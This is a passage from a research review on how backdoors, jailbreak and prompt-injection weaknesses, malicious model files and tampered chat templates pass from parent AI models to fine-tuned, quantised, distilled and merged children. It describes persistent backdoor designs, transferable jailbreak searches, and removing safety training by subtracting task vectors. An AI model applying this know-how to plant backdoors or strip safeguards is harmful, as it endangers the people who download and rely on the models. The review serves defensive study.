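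Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to copy, did little to remove backdoors in either study of agents. In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-using agent, attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6% over three rounds of training. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed its task, so leaking information did not lower it. Zhan and colleagues added reinforcement learning after their clean fine-tuning, and the ordinary backdoors' rates went from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. The reinforcement learning had far fewer steps than the fine-tuning and a peak step size a hundred times smaller, so it probably changed the weights much less.

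A backdoor from pretraining can become visible only after clean fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data to act as command-line agents. Attack success was low after pretraining, before the models had learned the conversation format, and rose when fine-tuning taught it to them. In the largest model (4 billion weights), after fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. In the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), the file-path trigger succeeded only 13.1% of the time.

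A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the model shows the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% on this measure could mean a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 8% to 92.7%, so it can't be compared directly with the other results.

### A rough range for s

These results can be turned into a survival probability by counting each fine-tuned model as one child. The table uses two cut-offs, 50% and 5%, and excludes any parent that was below the cut-off. It uses Cui and colleagues' results after fine-tuning on film reviews and Zhan and colleagues' results before reinforcement learning. Each of Zhou and colleagues' four settings counts as one child.

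| Study | Type of backdoor | Children at 50% or above | Children at 5% or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Ordinary | none | none |
| *You Are the Trigger* | Ordinary | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Ordinary | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Ordinary | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary (BadVLA) | 0 of 4 | unclear |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary | 4 of 7 | 6 of 9 |
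| Boisvert and colleagues | Ordinary | all | all |
| Khilar | Ordinary | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Designed to persist | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cui and colleagues | Designed to persist | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Designed to persist | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With every study weighted equally, s at the 50% cut-off is about 0.3 for ordinary backdoors and 0.8 for those designed to persist. At the 5% cut-off, the values are about 0.7 and 1. The 5% average excludes BadVLA because the robot measure cannot distinguish a backdoor that weak from general damage.

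These averages are only rough guides, because most of the individual studies give a value of exactly 0 or 1. This suggests that a parent with an ordinary backdoor is more likely to pass it to nearly all or nearly none of its fine-tuned children than to about 30% of them.

The choice of test can also change how many children count as flawed. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model had an attack success rate of 20% when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity. With the 5% cut-off, this child counts as flawed only in the first test.

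### How well the experiments match real fine-tuning

Researchers did all of these fine-tuning runs themselves, and the runs differ from common practice in ways that could raise or lower s. Adapters are more common than other fine-tunes on Hugging Face, but Cui and colleagues' main tests updated every weight. If adapters disturb a backdoor less, as the test with frozen weights suggests, experiments that update every weight underestimate how often backdoors survive in typical children.

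Some companies train the models they reuse much more than researchers did in the experiments. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short period of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that the further pretraining might remove a simple backdoor, but they tested models with at most 6 billion weights, far smaller than Kimi K2.5.

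The choice of data also matters. Zhan and colleagues' first experiments allowed some overlap between the attacker's data and the developer's, and the ordinary backdoors in the two smaller models had success rates of 49% and 40% after fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the tasks separate, the rates were 8% and 20%. The exact overlap was small, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed. In practice, an attacker and a developer could easily use the same public dataset.

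A backdoor that noticeably damages a model is also less likely to spread, because few people will choose that model as a parent. The ordinary backdoor cut the number of software problems that Zhan and colleagues' largest model could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. P-Trojan also did hidden damage in one case. After training on mathematics, the backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of the test problems, compared with 59% for a clean model given the same training.

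Publication bias probably raises the estimates for backdoors designed to persist, since a new attack that fails is harder to publish. P-Trojan's survival rate fell from near-perfect to 52% when another team tested it, which is consistent with this bias, although the task had also changed. The bias may lower the estimates for ordinary backdoors. In the studies by Cui, Zhou and Zhan and their colleagues, these are the baselines that a new method has to beat, so the researchers have little reason to make them last. Neither Khilar nor Boisvert and colleagues were promoting a more persistent design, and their ordinary backdoors survived almost completely.

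## Which flaws other than backdoors are inherited?

Children inherit many of their parents' unplanned weaknesses and sometimes the flaws in their parents' files. A child is usually about as easy to jailbreak as its parent, although many of the prompts that worked on the parent fail on the child. Some kinds of training make a weakness worse than it was in the parent. Whether a child inherits a file flaw depends mainly on which files and formats its developer reuses.

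### Jailbreaks

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts that jailbreak a parent also jailbreak the models fine-tuned from it. They took eight public chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of mathematics. This training did little damage to the models' refusals, since both parents and children almost always refused harmful requests made without a jailbreak.

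The researchers then ran an automated search, for 100 harmful requests, for added text that would make the parent comply. They tried the resulting prompts unchanged on the children. A transfer counted only if the same prompt worked on both parent and child. Average transfer rates ranged from 9% to 40%, depending on the parent.

Those rates are low partly because many of the prompts had already failed on the parent. Dividing each rate by the parent's success rate gives the chance that a prompt which works on the parent also works on a child. The last column of the table shows the results of running the search directly on the children.

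| Parent | Works on parent | Works on parent and child | Share that carries over | New search on the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 45% | 24.4% | 0.54 | 47.4% |
| Llama2-13b | 24% | 9.4% | 0.39 | 29.6% |
| Llama3-8b | 34% | 12.4% | 0.36 | 34.8% |
| Deepseek-7b | 43% | 17.2% | 0.40 | 43.8% |
| Qwen-7b | 48% | 17.8% | 0.37 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 54% | 30.0% | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Gemma-7b | 64% | 24.4% | 0.38 | 65.0% |
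| Baichuan2-7b | 72% | 39.6% | 0.55 | 70.2% |

On average, 44% of the prompts that work on a parent also work on its children. But when an attacker searches for new prompts, the success rates on parent and children differ by less than six percentage points in every family. Success rates on the parents range from 24% to 72%, so this match is good evidence that children inherit their parent's general level of weakness. An attacker whose old prompt fails on a child can probably find a new one.

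A prompt might also transfer because it works on language models in general. To check this, Tan and colleagues used prompts made on two models from the Llama 2 family, one of which was Llama2-7b. These prompts worked 40% of the time on children of Llama2-7b and 9% on average on children of the other seven parents. On children of Llama2-13b, a separately trained model from the same family, they worked only 0.6% of the time, while prompts made on Llama2-13b itself worked 9.4% of the time. The children of Deepseek-7b were an exception, because the Llama prompts worked slightly more often on them than prompts made on their own parent did, at 19.0% against 17.2%.

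Tan and colleagues also designed a search that favours prompts likely to transfer. Between 67% and 89% of the prompts it found that worked on a parent also worked on its children, with an average of 80%. As with backdoors, a flaw is more likely to carry over when an attacker has selected for persistence. However, many of these prompts also worked on unrelated models, often more than 60% of the time, so inheritance accounts for only part of the 80%.

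The same prompts transferred at similar rates to models derived in other ways. Averaged over the eight families, they transferred to 75% of fully fine-tuned children and 77% of adapter-trained ones. The rate was 76% when the fine-tuned children were quantised to eight bits and 74% at four bits. It dropped most, to 67%, after additional reinforcement learning based on human preferences.

The developer of a child model can reduce the transfer rate. Adding 1,000 examples of refused harmful requests to the fine-tuning data lowered it from 76% to 65%. Secretly rearranging and rescaling the parent's weights before fine-tuning lowered it to 26%. The second result is surprising because the rearranged model gives the same outputs as the original, so the same prompts jailbreak both until fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning must therefore affect the rearranged model quite differently, although Tan and colleagues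 found no noticeable loss of performance on its intended tasks.

### Prompt injection and hallucination

Tan and colleagues created the child models they tested, while Chen and colleagues tested 75 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child models from Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues chose pairs with many downloads and left out any in which a model lacked a chat template. In addition to the 520 jailbreak tests, they ran 4,900 prompt-injection tests and used 10,000 news passages to measure hallucination, which they counted as any statement the passage doesn't support.

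The table shows the child's rate minus the parent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges appear to exclude outliers.

| Weakness | Full supervised fine-tuning (19 pairs) | Adapter training (16 pairs) | Other or unclear (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | median −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | median 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | median 0.00 |
| Jailbreak | median −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | median −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | median −0.02 |
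| Prompt injection | median 0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) | median 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) | median 0.11 |

Adapter training left all three rates nearly unchanged in most pairs, though the prompt injection rate rose or fell sharply in a few. Full fine-tuning had a much larger effect on prompt injection, raising the success rate from parent to child by 22 percentage points in the median pair. This is possibly because supervised fine-tuning often teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably, so it also follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing.

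Chen and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning often makes jailbreaks more successful too, but their figures support a weaker claim. The median change was slightly negative, so jailbreak rates fell in at least half of the pairs, but in some they rose by as much as 0.36. For hallucination, the paper's formula gives the share of passages handled faithfully, which would reverse the direction of the change. The formula is probably a slip, because the text treats higher values as worse throughout.

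The contrast between adapters and full fine-tuning may have little to do with the method. The two groups of models also differ in their parents, training data and amount of training. When Tan and colleagues trained the same parents on the same data both ways, jailbreak prompts transferred about equally well to both sets of models. The contrast may instead arise because developers choose full fine-tuning when they want to change a model more.

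The rise in prompt injection also fits poorly with percolation, in which a clean parent cannot have a flawed child. Suppose a model counts as flawed when at least 30% of injections succeed. A parent at 20% is clean, but a typical increase of 22 points puts its child at 42%, which is flawed. Fine-tuning can therefore create this weakness as well as pass it on, so a calculation that traces flaws only from an original flawed model will underestimate how common the weakness is.

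### How quantisation changes behaviour

Rounding errors from quantisation can also change how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues tested four parent models and a popular 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit copy of each. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly behaved much like their parents, although hallucination tended to rise as precision fell. The changes were larger in the two small Sailor models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights, than in the two models with 7 and 8 billion.

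The paper contradicts itself about 2-bit copies. Its introduction says that low precision tends to increase jailbreak rates, especially at two bits, but its results section reports that jailbreak and prompt-injection rates often drop suddenly at two bits. The results section is more reliable because it describes the measurements. But a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer, because heavy rounding may damage a small model so much that it can't coherently answer a harmful request.

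Other evidence also suggests that very low precision has unpredictable effects. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) summarises an audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some copies, including 2-bit and 3-bit ones. They changed by no more than three points in any copy in a common 4-bit GGUF format.

Kaya compared three small chat models with their quantised copies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a second test, Kaya forced each reply to begin with the first few words of a compliant answer. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either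 test.

The 8-bit copies had about the same overall rates as the originals, but the judged outcome changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. The overall rate was also stable in Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but the set of prompts that worked changed even more. Testing a child model on a few saved prompts is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has inherited a weakness.

To find out what caused the 4-bit shifts, Kaya gave the models random or shuffled errors of the same size as the rounding errors. These moved compliance in both directions, with an average effect near zero. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which depends on the model and the software. Two people who quantise the same model with the same software and settings will usually get the same pattern, so their copies will tend to share any change in behaviour. A copy made with different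 software may not share it. The common 4-bit GGUF format did not change the behaviour of either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B.

Several other studies have found weaker safety behaviour at four bits:

- *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal of harmful requests fell by 18.8 percentage points in SmolLM2-1.7B, one of eight small models tested.
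- *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused 7.3% of harmful medical requests after quantisation, down from 10.2%. That is a relative fall of 28% but only three percentage points. Refusal rates across the five original models ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of parent mattered more than quantisation.
- *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found more deception and more compliance with harmful requests, while the model still followed ordinary instructions well.

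Good general performance does not show that a copy has kept its parent's safety behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compared measures of quality with measures of safety in quantised copies of six models. All 36 pairs of measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

An attacker can also exploit rounding. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantised. Such a parent would pass an ordinary safety test, and the harm would appear only in its quantised children.

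### Weaknesses passed on through training data

Distillation can pass on a weakness without copying any weights. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studies prompts that make a model produce extremely long outputs, which wastes the operator's computing power. The researchers found such prompts using a Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The prompts were somewhat less effective on DeepSeek-R1 itself and on Qwen models trained on the same outputs, but all of these models remained largely vulnerable. The prompts were much less effective on another Llama variant.

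In this case, shared training data mattered more than shared weights. The weakness may be a side effect of teaching the smaller models to produce long chains of reasoning like those in DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a similar effect among models of different sizes from the same company. The researchers optimised injected text on Qwen3-4B, where it succeeded 61.3% of the time on a selected set of tasks. It succeeded 24.7% of the time on Qwen3-32B and 24.4% on Qwen3-235B, but only 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models of such different sizes cannot be simple copies, so similar training data or distillation probably explains the transfer. The recorded graph seldom includes such links, so two models can share a weakness without a recorded common ancestor.

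### Flaws in model files

File flaws are easier to define than behavioural weaknesses, but incomplete scanning makes their inheritance hard to measure. Of the 16,977 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 136 (0.8%) had recorded children, compared with 2.7% of all models in Chen and colleagues' census. Flagged models are therefore less likely than others to have children, perhaps because many are test uploads or are little used.

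A child of a flagged model was roughly 8 to 12 times as likely to have a flag as a typical model on Hugging Face. Of the 419 children of flagged models, 43 had flags, or about 10%. Across the whole site, the 16,977 flagged models were 1.2% of the 1.4 million repositories the security database covered by April 2025, and 0.8% of the more than two million models Hugging Face had by the time of the study.

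If scanners checked every child, they would flag at least 10%, because the 10% figure counts unscanned children as unflagged. If they had examined only half of the children, for example, the 43 flags would represent about 20% of those examined.

This figure may overstate inheritance, however, because some flagged children may have acquired the problem independently, for instance if their developers used old software that saves files in an unsafe format. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because four parents account for 206 of the 419 children. One of them, the image-recognition model YOLO11, accounts for 100.

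Nguyen and colleagues also looked upwards, from flagged models to their parents. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a recorded parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. So most file flaws begin in the model where the scanner finds them, unless many flawed parents went unscanned. The downward search found 43 flagged children, which should equal the 57 because both numbers count flagged models with a flagged parent. They don't explain the difference, but if the downward search missed 14 flagged children, adding them raises the share of flagged children only to 13%.

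### The case of distilbert-student

A child model can inherit its parent's unsafe file format. The flagged text classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student stores its weights in a pickle file, which can run code when loaded, and only four of its 24 children moved to safetensors, a format that cannot run code.

The other 20 may not have inherited any malicious code. When a developer fine-tunes such a model, the software first loads the parent's file, which can run any malicious code in it on the developer's computer. The software then trains the weights and writes them to a new file. The new file may use the same unsafe format, but it normally doesn't contain the old code. The code's survival probability could therefore be much lower than the format's 0.83, although several children did trigger scanner warnings.

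Adapters carry a more direct risk because code hidden in the parent model's file can run whenever someone loads that file with the adapter, even if the adapter's file is safe.

In this family, direct use of the parent exposed far more people than inheritance did. The parent had more than 655,000 downloads, compared with 11,925 for all 24 children combined. Nguyen and colleagues also found references to the parent in 449 code repositories and 82 web applications hosted on Hugging Face, none of which are included in reach.

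### Malicious copies at the edge of the graph

An attacker can repackage a model and harm the people who download the altered copy, without tampering with a popular parent. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, run for the security site Malspark on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, or about one in every 650,000 repositories. By the next day the models had been downloaded 2,428 times, though fewer people may have been affected because one person can download a model several times.

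All five were GGUF files, a format people typically use to run a finished model rather than to train a new one. One attacker hid a program after the weights, in a part of the file that normal software ignores, and later changed the chat template so that the model would tell users to run a command that started the hidden program. The other attacker's template gave AI agents false instructions when a trigger phrase appeared. Neither method required changing the weights.

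Such copies are likely to have few or no children, so each flaw may have a reach of only one. Downloads are therefore a better measure of harm than reach for this kind of attack. If someone built on one of these models, the hidden program would probably be lost when the software wrote a new file, because the software reads only the weights and the descriptive fields. A tampered template could survive if the developer copied it.

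### Which flaws survive which derivations

The table summarises the evidence for derivations with one parent, including the earlier results for backdoors. The last two rows are based mostly on how the file formats work, because few experiments have tested whether file flaws are inherited.

| Flaw | Full fine-tuning | Adapter training | Quantisation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Kept or weakened, depending on its design | Probably kept | Amplified if designed for it; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
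| General weakness to jailbreaks | Usually kept; sometimes amplified | Kept | Kept at 8 bits; weakened or amplified at 4 bits or fewer | Unknown |
| A particular jailbreak prompt | Weakened: about 44% carry over, or 80% if chosen to transfer | Similar to full fine-tuning for prompts chosen to transfer | Mostly kept | Unknown |
| Weakness to prompt injection | Amplified | Usually kept | Mostly kept at 4 and 8 bits; often weakened at 2 bits | Unknown |
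| Hallucination | Slightly weakened | Kept | Often amplified at low precision | Unknown |
| Weakness to prompts that cause very long outputs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly kept in one study |
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Format often kept; code probably removed | Kept in the parent's file | Removed by conversion to GGUF | Removed |
| Tampered chat template | Kept if copied | Kept if reused | Kept if copied | Removed unless copied separately |

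## What happens to a flaw when models are merged?

Merging a backdoored model with several clean ones usually weakens an ordinary backdoor, but a backdoor designed for merging often survives. Merging does not dilute a flaw that all the parent models share, such as one inherited from a common ancestor. For unplanned weaknesses, such as a tendency to hallucinate, the merged model often resembles one parent more than the average of all the parents.

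### The arithmetic of merging

Most merging methods combine models that developers fine-tuned from the same base model. The software subtracts the base model's weights from each parent's, multiplies each difference by a coefficient, and adds the results to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + … + λₙ(θₙ − θ_base)

Here θ is a model's set of weights, and λ, usually between 0 and 1, is the share of a parent's changes that the merged model receives. Researchers call each difference a task vector. Simple averaging sets λ to 1/n for each of n parents. Task arithmetic, which combines models with different skills, typically sets λ to 0.3 for each parent, however many there are. TIES, another common method, first drops the smallest changes. If parents would move a weight in opposite directions, it then follows the direction with the larger total change.

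A small coefficient weakens a planted change along with everything else the parent learned. Suppose a backdoor works if the trigger adds at least 4 points to the model's score for the attacker's chosen answer, and the planted change adds 10 points at full strength. In the table, effects add together, which is only roughly true of real models.

| Where the backdoor is | Points added by the trigger | Does it work? |
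|---|---|---|
| One parent, coefficient 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Yes |
| One parent, coefficient 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | No |
| One parent, coefficient 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | No |
| Two parents, coefficient 0.3 each | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |
| One parent, coefficient 0.1, planted change five times as large | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Yes |
| One parent, coefficient 0.1, trigger already adds 3.5 points in the base model | 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | Yes |
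| The base model, and fine-tuning left it alone | 10 | Yes |

In the last row there is no dilution because the formula includes the base model's weights at full strength.

Under the formula, a merge can restore a backdoor that both parents had lost. Suppose the base model has the 10-point backdoor and fine-tuning removed it completely from both parents. Each parent then differs from the base by −10 points, so merging them with coefficients of 0.3 gives 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 points, just enough for the backdoor to work. With coefficients of 0.5, the total is zero.

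### Backdoors designed for merging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who contributes one model can compromise a merge without knowing the other models or the merging coefficients. The experiments used versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, each fine-tuned for a different image-recognition task. Each merge combined one backdoored model with five clean ones.

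Before merging, four ordinary backdoors succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. After merging, none succeeded more than 28.3% of the time, and the success rate was below 10% in 35 of the 40 combinations of backdoor, task and merging method. The BadMerging backdoor, by contrast, succeeded 97% to 100% of the time after merging. With task arithmetic, the compromised merged model averaged 76.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.5% for an entirely clean merge, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

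The attack uses a trigger that already tends to mislead the base model, and trains the backdoor to work whether the merging coefficient is large or small. Neither part was enough alone. The attack succeeded at most 52% of the time without the training, and at most 22% without such a trigger.

Much of the flaw was already in the base model. Merging only the five clean models by task arithmetic produced a model that the trigger fooled 96% of the time on the attacker's task. Adding a clean sixth model for that task lowered the rate to 18%, while adding the backdoored one instead raised it to 98%. The backdoored model mostly preserved a weakness that a clean model for the task would have greatly reduced.

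Another version of the attack targeted tasks that other people's models contributed and succeeded 89% to 100% of the time in the main tests. A flaw can therefore affect a skill the merged model got from a clean parent.

### A backdoor as a direction

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolated the planted change by comparing two models fine-tuned for the same task, one clean and one backdoored, and subtracting the clean one's weights from the other's. Adding the resulting "backdoor vector" to a clean model's weights installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model's weights weakens the backdoor. As the researchers added more of the vector, attack success rose sharply while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

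They then merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, giving each a coefficient of 0.1. They also combined several backdoor vectors into one, keeping only the weights that all of them moved in the same direction. The table shows average attack success on two image-recognition tasks with 100 categories each.

| Backdoor in one of ten parents | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
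| Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, several vectors combined | 12% | 29% |
| BadMerging | 27% | 84% |
| BadMerging, several vectors combined | 97% | 99.99% |

Zhang, Chi and colleagues reported rates above 90% for merges of models trained on a single task, far higher than the 27% for BadMerging. But the combined version shows that a backdoor can survive dilution to a tenth.

Subtracting a known backdoor vector can weaken an unknown backdoor, because vectors from different attacks point in partly similar directions. When Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the vector of a simple backdoor triggered by a white square, BadMerging's success rate fell from 27% to 21% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 67% on ImageNet100, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The combined backdoors still succeeded 95% and 99.8% of the time.

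The same operation can remove a safeguard. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the task vector of safety training from a model can recover an unaligned version.

### Merging as a remedy

A developer can use merging to clean a suspect model because ordinary backdoors fade in a merge. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) starts with a backdoored model and a trusted copy of its base. It resets randomly selected weights to the base model's values, then briefly fine-tunes the resulting model on a small clean dataset. It also resets the model's internal representations of 200 suspicious words.

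In tests on the language model BERT, using three sets of reviews, average attack success fell from 100% to between 12% and 18%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at practically 100%, so the drop came from the other steps. One of the 21 backdoored models still showed the planted behaviour 66% of the time.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) used only averaging in *Here's a Free Lunch*. Five kinds of backdoor in BERT models that classified film reviews initially succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. Averaging each backdoored model with one clean model trained on the same reviews reduced the success rates to between 35% and 66%.

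Averaging the five backdoored models with one another worked better, leaving rates of 4% to 49%. A clean model's ordinary mistakes produce rates of 4% to 41% on this test, so most of the backdoors were almost gone. Each backdoor was in only one model, so the other four diluted it.

A clean parent does not always help this much. When Arora and colleagues averaged the film-review model with a clean one trained on a different set of reviews, from IMDB, a backdoor with rare trigger words still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced the rate to 13%. The amount of training also mattered. When they averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean model trained for three, the backdoor worked 67% of the time, more often than with any other combination of training amounts they tried.

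*BadJudge* (2025) later used merging as a defence for language models that grade other models' answers. It merged two poisoned parents, each with a coefficient of 0.5.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, got less encouraging results when they merged two backdoored image models with four clean ones. Even with the best existing merging method, attack success stayed above 70% on the backdoored models' tasks. It also rose on some of the clean models' tasks.

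One remedy identifies weights that seem related to a backdoor and resets them to the base model's values during the merge. It lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with existing methods and reduced accuracy by about 1%. If an attack succeeded 70% of the time under existing methods, it would still succeed at least 60% of the time under this one.

Merging can also repair unintended weaknesses. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety that fine-tuning causes. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging medical and financial models with a safety-trained one made them safer with little loss of skill.

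But dilution removes wanted behaviour as readily as flaws. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two instruction-tuned models with their base models, which had less safety training, and the merged models' scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base models' scores. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* similarly found that popular merging methods pass on a parent's poor safety behaviour along with its skills.

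### What happens in published merges

Attackers and defenders chose the parents in most of these experiments, but Chen and colleagues tested eight merges that people had published on Hugging Face. They chose the most downloaded merges from the largest clusters and added five from the Qwen2.5 family. The merges had two or three parents each and usually resembled the best or the worst of them. In two groups, the hallucination rate approached that of the best parent, and in another it nearly matched that of the worst.

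Chance alone could produce such a pattern in so few groups. If a merged model's rate fell at random between those of two parents, half the time it would be closer to one parent than to their average. At least six of eight groups would then fit this pattern about 14% of the time. The 24 comparisons from measuring hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection in each group are not independent, because they all come from the same eight merges. The sample also favours popular models, and people may be less likely to download a merge that turned out badly.

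A controlled experiment suggests one reason a single parent might dominate. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to grade how harmful medical prompts are and another to refuse jailbreak attempts. They merged the two with equal coefficients, using four methods.

| Behaviour | Grading parent | Refusing parent | Average of parents | Merged models |
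|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak attempts | 0.8% | 88.0% | 44.4% | 81–85% |
| Grades harmfulness correctly | 77.0% | 0.8% | 38.9% | 0.6–13% |

The merged models were close to the refusing parent on both tests. That parent was trained on about 29 times as much data, and its weights had changed four to five times as much in each layer. With equal coefficients, its larger changes dominated the sum. This fits the result that a backdoored model keeps more of its backdoor when it has been trained longer.

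Size is only part of the explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both parents the same amount of data, three of the four methods still almost eliminated the grading skill. With the fourth, the merged model lost most of its refusals instead.

### What decides whether a flaw survives

The table compares how often backdoors worked after merging. Arora and colleagues used BERT, and the other three studies used CLIP.

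| Study | Backdoored parents | Coefficient | Ordinary backdoors | Designed for merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, clean parent trained on the same reviews | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 35–66% | not tested |
| Arora and colleagues, clean parent trained on IMDB reviews | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 64–99.5% | not tested |
| Arora and colleagues, five different backdoors | 5 of 5 | 0.2 | 4–49% | not tested |
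| Zhang, Chi and colleagues, task arithmetic | 1 of 6 | 0.3 | 0.3–25% | 98–100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.2–0.3% | 27–99.99% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 of 6 | varied | above 70% | not tested |

Whether a backdoor was designed for merging makes the largest difference. At coefficients of 0.3 and below, no ordinary backdoor in a single parent reached 50%, while most of those designed for merging did. Ordinary backdoors depend heavily on the coefficient, so published merges may be riskier than the experiments with six or ten parents suggest. The models that Chen and colleagues tested had only two or three parents, which would give coefficients of 0.33 to 0.5 under equal weighting. However, one model in their census had 65 recorded parents.

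Parents that share a flaw reinforce it. Pawlak and colleagues found that adding a second backdoor vector strengthened the first, especially when both had the same task and target answer. This may be why the two backdoored parents in Yang and colleagues' merges had such a strong effect, although the type of backdoor also differed.

The clearest example of a shared flaw is a weakness in the base model that the merged models have in common. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of models fine-tuned from Llama 2. The merges almost never complied with plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks that exploited weaknesses in Llama 2 also worked on them. Merging more models fine-tuned from the same flawed base would not help unless fine-tuning had already weakened the flaw in some of them.

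### Three possible inheritance rules

A model of how flaws spread needs a rule for merges, and the evidence suggests three candidates:

1. One flawed parent is enough, as in percolation.
2. Merging dilutes the flaw, which survives only if the flawed parents' combined coefficient is above a threshold.
3. The majority decides, so the flaw survives only if more than half of the parents have it.

Suppose a merge has three parents with equal coefficients, and each independently has a 20% chance of carrying the flaw. The merged model has a 49% chance of carrying it under the first rule and a 10% chance under the majority rule. Under the dilution rule, the chance depends on the threshold. If the threshold is below one third, one flawed parent is enough. If it is between one third and two thirds, at least two parents must be flawed, as under the majority rule. Adding parents raises a merged model's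 exposure under the first rule, while adding clean parents lowers it under the other two.

BadMerging and the combined backdoor vectors are the best evidence for the first rule, since one backdoored parent among six or ten was enough to backdoor the merged model. Chen and colleagues' results partly fit the rule, because some merges matched their worst parent, but others matched their best, which contradicts it.

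The dilution rule explains more of the results. If a backdoor counts as present when it succeeds at least 50% of the time, the threshold coefficient is above 0.3 for the ordinary image backdoors and below 0.1 for the strongest designed ones. In the BERT experiments, three of the five ordinary backdoors survived at a coefficient of 0.5 when the other parent was trained on the same reviews, and all five survived when it was trained on IMDB reviews. The threshold therefore depends on both the flaw and the other parents.

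The majority rule has the weakest evidence. Arora and colleagues attribute their results to each backdoor becoming a "minority" in the merge, but adding clean parents also lowered the backdoored parent's coefficient, so dilution explains the same results. In Yang and colleagues' merges, two backdoored parents out of six were enough to backdoor the merged model. TIES does settle conflicts over each weight by a kind of vote, but larger changes count for more. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the refusing parent prevailed over a single other parent in 73.5% of these conflicts.

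A flaw in a chat template is inherited differently from a flaw in the weights, because software cannot average two templates. Whoever makes the merge must copy one parent's template or write a new one. A tampered template is therefore passed on in full if it is the one copied, and otherwise not at all, regardless of the merge coefficients.

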